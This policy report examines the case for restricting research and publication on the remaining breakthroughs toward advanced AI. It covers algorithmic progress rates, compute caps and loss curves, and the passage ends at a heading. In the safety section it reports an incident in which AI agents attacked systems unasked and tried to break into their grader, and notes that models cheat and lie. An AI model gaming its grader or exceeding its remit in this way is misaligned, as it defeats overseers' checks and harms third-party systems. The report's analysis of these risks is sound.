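# Restricting publication and research on the remaining breakthroughs toward advanced AI

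## What are the remaining breakthroughs, and what could be restricted?

Restrictions on AI research limit who may learn about or carry out work that makes AI systems more capable. Most AI policy deals with things officials can see and count, such as chips, data centres and products on sale, but these restrictions deal with ideas. Some researchers think that a few ideas, the *remaining breakthroughs*, still separate current AI from systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. The same ideas might lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all such work. Whoever finds one has to decide whether to publish it, and governments may want a say in that decision.

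### Compute, data and algorithms

Today's leading systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) in a stretch of text. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this across trillions of tokens. Later stages add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

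Compute, data and algorithms jointly determine the result of training. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, commonly approximated as six operations per parameter per token. A network with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or FLOP. Data includes both the text and the tasks on which the model practises. Algorithms are the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the way of scoring its attempts. One input can partly substitute for another. For example, a method that reaches the same ability with half the arithmetic has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers have tried to measure how fast such gains arrive.

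Algorithms spread more easily than chips because an algorithm may fit on a few pages, and a laboratory that explains it to a competitor still has it. Chips come from a handful of very expensive factories, and each can be in only one data centre at a time. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. Once a method is published, anyone can copy it for free and nobody can recall it, though readers still need compute to use it and papers leave out a lot of engineers' know-how.

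### The candidates

**Continual learning**, meaning lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended, comes first on most lists of remaining breakthroughs. Researchers often describe it as a major missing component, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk given at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three mechanisms: information that accumulates within a session and then disappears, notes or files that persist between sessions, and changes to the model's parameters. Commercial products already learn in the first two ways. Learning through parameter changes is still mostly confined to research, partly because of the long-standing problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network knew before.

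*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a learner with parameters θ and a stored state *s*. Experience *e* updates both: (θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*). In today's agents, θ stays fixed and only *s*, the notes and saved skills, changes.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents learn from earlier problems. It gave them sequences of related problems with a hidden common structure, such as forty questions about a database with deliberately confusing column names. Each system ran once with its history and once without, and the difference counted as learning. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view, captured about 25% of the available improvement. The same model with a notepad captured 18%, and other purpose-built memory systems also did poorly for their cost. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback.

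Those models are now old. *Continual Learning Exam* tested newer ones in October 2026 on 120 professional tasks, each with five linked assignments. The best system, Anthropic's agent Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. These scores are hard to read as a measure of learning alone, because an agent can fail the third assignment either because it has forgotten the second or because it lacks the skill for the third. The results also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

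The gap looks narrower than it did a year ago, but it is still open. Epoch AI, a research group, has models play a game in which software condenses the history when it gets too long, after which models can keep specific information only through their notes. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable models do significantly better when the history can grow longer before it is condensed, which suggests that the newest systems make better use of a long memory than others do. Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) describes an open language model that analyses its own errors and modifies its own parameters. This does not establish that such a method would hold up over months of work in a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

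**Learning from far fewer examples** is a related but separate candidate. A child may hear something like 100 million words by adolescence, while a large language model trains on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because the child also sees and touches things, and the model ends up with far more facts. Models can pick up a new pattern from two or three examples in a prompt, but they don't learn as efficiently during training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalize dramatically worse than people, and he treated this as the most fundamental problem. This candidate may have the largest consequences for policy, because a method that needs far less data could also need far less compute, and controls on chips would then hold back fewer people.

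**Reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks** would extend a method that already works very well where a program can check answers, because a model can practise on such tasks endlessly. Mathematics is the extreme case, since the proof language Lean lets a computer verify every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. No such checker exists for judging which experiment is worth a month's work or whether a business plan is sound.

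In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three practitioners what technical reason could explain why superintelligence still didn't exist in 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to weak judgment and to models that cannot check their own work well enough. Beren Millidge, of the company Zyphra, described a scenario in which AI excels at whatever people put into a benchmark but performs poorly outside it, and continual learning remains unsolved. Millidge thought this scenario unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent in practice.

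Laboratories can also make more kinds of work checkable. In *Continual Learning Exam*, an AI evaluator grades work in finance, law and healthcare against 16,125 human-written criteria. The paper also offers the tasks as training material. An exam of this kind is itself capabilities research, meaning work intended to make AI systems able to do more, which complicates any proposal to restrict methods but leave measurement unrestricted.

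**A different paradigm** is the most radical candidate. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from human text. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two founders argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old learning as it learns new things, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of a network's little-used units. The best-known paper on that method, published in *Nature* in 2024, dealt mainly with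 a different failure, in which networks lose the capacity to learn new things. So far this is only a research programme, and language models have kept improving without it.

**Automated AI research** is a way of finding the other four breakthroughs. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, the third guest in Patel's discussion, gave the usual argument that if an agent were even 0.1% better than every human researcher, people could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and their number would outweigh other bottlenecks. Schulman replied, in effect, that a model which writes far more code than a person does not make that person a hundred times as productive, because whatever the model does badly then holds up the work.

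*Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning agents in five tiers, with designing investigations at the fourth and choosing research problems at the fifth. It places current commercial agents at the first tier and the beginnings of the second. The tiers are cumulative, so the ranking assumes that autonomous research has to wait for good continual learning. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make that assumption doubtful, because a system can evidently contribute to first-rate research while remembering very little from one project to the next.

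### Is any breakthrough needed?

The list assumes that something is missing, but some people think larger training runs, longer histories, better notes and more practice tasks will gradually close each gap. The past year's record favors this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not. OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure of how well they predict text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the company suggested it as a way to follow progress. Such a curve can show that improvement continues, but not whether it came from one idea or many small ones.

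O'Neill gave the most careful version of the doubt, which depends on how far the present recipe, transformers plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Nobody knows how large that gap is, but if it is large, automated researchers who only refine the recipe may run into its limits. Schulman expected a cycle in which a new model astonishes people, seems dull within a month or so, and is replaced by the next, repeating an unknown number of times.

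A rule about publication has a clear target if one paper contains the missing idea, but hardly any if progress consists of thousands of engineering improvements that companies already keep private. In that case, limits on compute, or on the use of AI in AI research, would be more effective. The evidence as of late 2026 leans towards steady improvement for work that can be checked, but doesn't settle whether judgment and lasting learning will progress the same way.

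### The ladder of restrictions

Most work on these candidates is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Continual learning, for example, would make an assistant better at its job every week. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that it could also let an agent's goals drift after release and make tests before release less informative. The essay describes opaque changes to parameters as a much greater concern than memories in readable text, so the case for restriction depends on the method even within one candidate.

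In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the other standard term, "information hazard", for a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to create the risk. A remaining breakthrough could be either. If a laboratory announces only that some approach works, rivals still learn which approach to pursue.

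Possible responses range from mild to strict. In the mildest, **an author withholds a result**, as the physicist Enrico Fermi did in 1940 when, under pressure from Leo Szilard, he did not publish his measurement of how graphite absorbs neutrons. In the next, **a laboratory delays a paper**. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Both restrictions are voluntary, and the motive may as easily be commercial as protective.

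The best current example of the middle rungs comes from cryptography, where AI is the research tool rather than the subject. **Results go only to vetted readers** when the discoverers brief only a few chosen people. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The announcement described no immediate and widespread threat. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that neither the government nor the companies have named the algorithms and that, as Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

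At the next level, **an outside body reviews research before publication**. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking service, has proposed something close to this. According to a Reuters report described in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), the agency would get a first look at significant findings, and people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances. A first look is weaker than a veto, but a reviewer with the power to classify findings can use that power to block publication.

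When **the state classifies** a result, disclosing it becomes an offence. US law on nuclear weapons goes furthest. The government reads it as making design information secret from the moment anyone conceives it, even a private citizen with no clearance.

The strictest measure **stops the research itself**, not just its publication. According to Faisal, Anthropic has held off AI cryptography work since October, Google's came to a standstill in November, and OpenAI has paused too, all at the NSA's request. Soghoian goes further and writes that the agency shut the work down. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes reports that it asked for a pause. Accounts therefore differ on who made the decision, and a request from an agency with power over a company's business is hard to classify as either a voluntary choice or a ban. Some draft treaties would make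 the ban explicit for AI research proper.

Restrictions on finished models differ from restrictions on research and publication. A company can sell access to a model and keep its methods secret, which is common practice, or publish a method without releasing a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes staff who think some systems should never reach the public. Holding such a system back protects people from its misuse, but the company can still use it in its own laboratory, where it may help find the next breakthrough. Anthropic has asked Congress to look at this internal use. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next frontier model to January and proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve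 their successors.

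## How much does a new algorithm bring powerful AI closer?

Keeping a method secret, or stopping people from looking for it, slows AI only as much as the method would have advanced it. Researchers measure that advance by how much less training compute is needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of the reduction from algorithmic progress as a whole range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. A limit on compute might remain effective for four years at the low end of that range and for one year at the high end.

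### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The usual measure of an algorithmic improvement is its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some ability and a new method needs only *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to one of *f* × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old. Better training data counts too, since outsiders can rarely separate its effect from that of a better algorithm. Anson Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress" in the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

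The cleanest way to measure algorithmic progress would be to train models of many sizes with the methods of several different years. This costs too much at frontier scale, so most researchers use data from existing models instead. They need each model's release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its ability. Companies often don't disclose training compute, and few benchmarks stay difficult long enough to compare models released several years apart.

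Some researchers then draw lines on a graph. They choose a score, find the first model that reached it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, and measure how steeply the compute falls. Others fit an equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), of which Ho is also the lead author, uses

capability = *k* · log₁₀(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from ten times more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with log₁₀(compute) lower by Δ*b*/*k*. Because *k* is the divisor, a small error in it can greatly change the estimated fall in compute. If the true fall is tenfold, Δ*b*/*k* is 1, but a researcher who estimates *k* at half its true value gets 2, a hundredfold fall. The paper's main estimate of *k* is based on 12 models from three generations of Meta's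 Llama.

### Why the estimates differ

The figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months. Their study covers only pretraining and stops before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any one time. Ho calls that assumption clearly false in the Epoch AI essay, and accepts that correcting it could make the estimated rate much slower or faster.

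The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls. Scores come from an index that averages ten benchmarks, and each score has its own trend line. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gave 57, which Scher rounds to 60. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. On the steepest, xAI's Grok 3 reached the score first with a huge amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, a difference too large to come from one week's improvement in methods.

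A commenter objected that the result depended on two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Two other objections remain. Newer developers may train with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models do more computing each time they answer, so some of the computing saved in training is needed later, when the model is used. Scher's own best guess is lower than the title suggests, at a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

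The two studies also measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how fast the price of an existing ability falls. Forecasts about superintelligence depend more on frontier progress, or how much better methods would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. Catch-up can go faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's output (distillation). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. More recently, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook its Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, although the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

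Distillation requires a stronger model for the weaker one to learn from. If every developer obeyed a limit and nobody trained the stronger model, this source of savings would disappear. Recent catch-up rates therefore probably overstate what would happen under such a limit. They are a better guide to a world in which some companies or countries keep training stronger models.

Other estimates fall in between. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a factor of about 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures, with halving times of six to eight months, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One of the three is based on the falling price of using models, not on training, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho's current guess is a factor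 of 10 a year when post-training (everything after pretraining) is included.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (with later data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6× (10× and 20× by other methods) | 2× to 50× (main method) |
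| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (around a guess of 20×) |

Both 3 and 10 fall within every range in the last column, so the data support "several times a year" but not much more precision.

### What the rate means for a compute cap

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and governments forbid training runs above 10²⁴. Better methods have to cut the requirement a hundredfold before the capability fits under the cap. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, this takes

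*t* = log(100) / log(*r*)

years. At 3 times a year the cap holds for about 4.2 years, at 10 times for 2 years, and at 60 times for 1.1 years. To keep the capability out of reach for longer, regulators would have to lower the cap by the same factor every year. After five years at the middle rate, the capability would need only 10²¹ FLOP. One H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip could do the job in under two weeks at full speed, or perhaps a month at the speed real training runs achieve. Nobody knows whether methods can improve that far. The rates describe the past, and there must be a floor somewhere.

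The starting point is uncertain too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, in many cases far less (reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have stopped few of that year's Claude models. If the dangerous capability needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, the stricter cap of 10²⁴ FLOP lasts about a year and a half instead of two years.

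The calculation also assumes that a method which saves 90% of the compute in a giant run saves 90% in a small one. This seems wrong for the most important methods.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. Such a method is scale-dependent, and anyone who tested it only in small runs would think it was only a modest improvement. In the equation above, it raises *k*, so each tenfold increase in compute adds more ability. Ho and colleagues had looked for effects of this kind and judged them negligible.

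*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the source of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had credited to algorithms between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern transformer and replaced individual components, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the way the network represents word order, with their older equivalents. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9. Because improvements overlap, combining the claims of individual papers exaggerates progress.

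They then trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes: transformers and the older LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of a typical large model in 2023, gives an advantage of 352 times. A second change, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, was in how to divide compute between more parameters and more data, and it added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. The other changes the group counted added a combined factor of 2.6. Together, these factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

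At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, less than chips improved in ten years. If that pattern continues, the compute cap in the example would stay effective for much longer than the simple formula suggests, because methods that greatly improve a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would do less for a run of 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more broadly that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, by shrinking the benefit of new methods and making it harder to tell which ones are worth having.

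Their results also expose a problem with using a single yearly rate. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, appear to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. A high yearly rate may therefore reflect bigger budgets applied to one old idea.

The weak point is the extrapolation from small experiments to much larger models, because small errors in the slope become large ones. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results come from runs about five orders of magnitude smaller than the models they are meant to explain. The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete, partly because models improved in the year before the essay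 without much growth in training compute.

Training data may explain the rest. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the designs of the two networks look fairly similar. Beren Millidge attributes most of the gain to training data, which developers now filter heavily, often generate with other models, and tailor to the tasks they care about. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on this data, and publication rules would do little to slow this kind of progress.

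The conventional model writes capability as *C* = *A* · *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute, so making algorithms a thousand times better has the same effect as using a thousand times more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in *A* would then produce a limited gain until more chips arrived. Whitfill and colleagues build a model in which spending on compute also drives the discovery of algorithms. In their model, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows in proportion to compute, so when growth in compute slows, growth in task length slows too. They assume that software alone can't produce runaway progress, so their model isn't evidence against that possibility.

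### How much compute it takes to find a method

A cap on compute might also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need chips for experiments. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the reports on these models and their predecessors, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers used. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments, where the paper gave enough detail, and noted how powerful the hardware was.

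The computing requirements were small. The 2017 experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine, whose eight chips together were about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers can show that they work without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, took negligible arithmetic but the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

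Barnett then asked how many of the 36 could have appeared under various compute caps. About half could have appeared under a cap of eight H100s, which fit in one server. A cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would also have allowed about half. Even an extremely strict rule would therefore still have allowed much of this research. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

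The count includes only the experiments that papers reported. It omits failed experiments and often the later, much larger runs that showed a method still worked at scale. It also omits all of post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would waste less and look for methods that need less computing. Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the total number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level would begin to constrain research.

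Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues weigh them by effect, and the transformer shows that both can be right. It took very little compute to find and brought very large gains once companies had the compute to scale it up. A comment on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes the same point about three major advances, including the transformer, which all first appeared in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The counterargument is that many of a laboratory's ideas work in small runs but fail in large ones, which Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described as common. Under a compute cap, people would probably keep finding promising methods but have more trouble telling which would work at scale. These methods would also accumulate, and anyone who later broke the cap or waited for it to end could try them in large runs.

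*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders. In its model, these developers could slow down substantially if leading companies keep their methods secret, but they still catch up in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't fall to zero. By this reasoning, withholding a paper delays other developers until they find the same method themselves, and Barnett's figures suggest that for many methods the necessary equipment isn't much of an obstacle.

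### OpenAI's loss record

All of these estimates are based on models from 2025 or earlier. The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of prediction quality, published in November 2026. Pachocki (2026) released it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support shared limits on development based partly on prediction quality. The record covers base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet had any reinforcement learning.

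Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". Do this for every token in a text the model hasn't seen, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

This number is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. On a test set from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The (geometric) average probability that the model gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for this model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the average would be about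 50%.

The timing of the fall in pretraining loss surprised people more than the level it reached. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate, but takes a little over five months at the new one. The second line is based only on the models OpenAI has released since the break, so the next few releases could change the exact multiple.

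The chart omits training compute, as Raschka notes, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude points towards methods and data, at least at Anthropic. A METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise said that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also falls over time, but the two companies test on different code, so only the slopes are comparable.

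There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and found that the choice of text made little difference.

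METR's main caution is about inferring ability from loss. Two broad indices of capability, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend to match the one in loss, so the sevenfold acceleration in loss is not a sevenfold acceleration in AI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation METR offered on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time, whereas a benchmark lets the model write at length before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its regular reports.

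Earlier models already showed that prediction loss and capability can diverge widely. In an Anthropic analysis reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a clearly lower capability score. In the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, and nearly all the progress came from work done after pretraining. Ivanov estimates that open models' capability at a constant loss rose 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. By that estimate, roughly half of recent progress would have continued even if prediction had stopped improving. A missing idea could therefore improve either prediction or what models can do at a given loss.

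### Can AI find the next method?

If AI systems can invent training methods themselves, past rates of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to future ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities needed for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. An AI system that learned more from each experiment than human researchers do would also need fewer chips, which would further weaken the case for hardware caps.

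Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on what economists call the returns to research. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles training efficiency, the returns equal 1. Progress slows if the returns are below 1 and accelerates if they are above it, because each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips support enough extra AI research to bring the next doubling sooner. Published estimates fall both above and below 1. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that several of them assume 3-fold progress a year and would be higher if the rate were 10-fold. But some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger training runs, which would lower the estimates. Ho leans towards thinking compute is a serious bottleneck, but still gives roughly a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

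OpenAI's leadership appears more confident. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI has brought to mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. But a pretraining idea is harder to check than a proof, because its value may show only in a very large run. An AI system that could predict the results of large runs from small ones would remove much of the obstacle that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

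## Would restricting the research buy useful time?

The case for restricting research has four premises: powerful AI may come soon, methods for making it safe are lagging behind, the pace of progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and nobody can take back an idea once it is published. If all four are true, stopping people from finding or sharing those ideas gives safety researchers more time. Much of the detailed work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now accepts parts of the case but opposes a halt.

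### How close is powerful AI, and how far behind is safety?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing more and more of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions were ready. Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building its own next generation.

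Some academics doubt that anything so dramatic is happening. Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its systems. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said this showed that the technology was helpful, not that it had made a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train". Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing but also very sincere beliefs. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing days earlier. These comments came before the autumn's mathematical proofs and OpenAI's loss record, which are harder to explain as marketing. But broad capability indices have not accelerated to match the loss record, and a company can write eight times as much code without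 doing eight times as much research.

There is less disagreement about safety. Amodei's main evidence is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites more ordinary failures. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

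How much time would be useful depends on the size of the gap. Amodei believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a halt that could last decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that careless developers can make things much worse, but calls even Anthropic's standard of care woefully inadequate.

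### Can one missing idea set the pace?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a single paper can matter enormously. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of the 2017 transformer paper, which made it practical to train useful models on specialised chips. They think AI that can do AI research might be one breakthrough away, or five. They worry most about a method that would work on ordinary consumer hardware, because measures against superintelligence would have to become much more intrusive and would still fail sooner.

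Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one such jump, the transformer, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at a threefold improvement a year. The 352-fold advantage extrapolated to the scale of a 2023 model would equal more than five years. Regulators have plenty of warning that a compute cap is losing its effect when the compute needed falls steadily by a factor of three each year, but they may have hardly any when it falls in a jump.

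A few ideas may well explain most of the measured progress in pretraining up to 2023, but Forethought stresses in its notes that their advantage grew with compute. So even if research stopped, methods everyone already has would keep producing gains as long as training runs could keep growing. Scher and colleagues accept this and want limits on both compute and research.

Two of the premises, that powerful AI is near and that it depends on a missing idea, are also in tension. If larger runs of present methods will produce powerful AI within a year or two, secrecy about ideas achieves little, because no missing idea is holding it back. If progress does depend on one, powerful AI could still be decades away. Both premises hold only if an idea is missing but could be found soon, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect.

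### What governments could not undo

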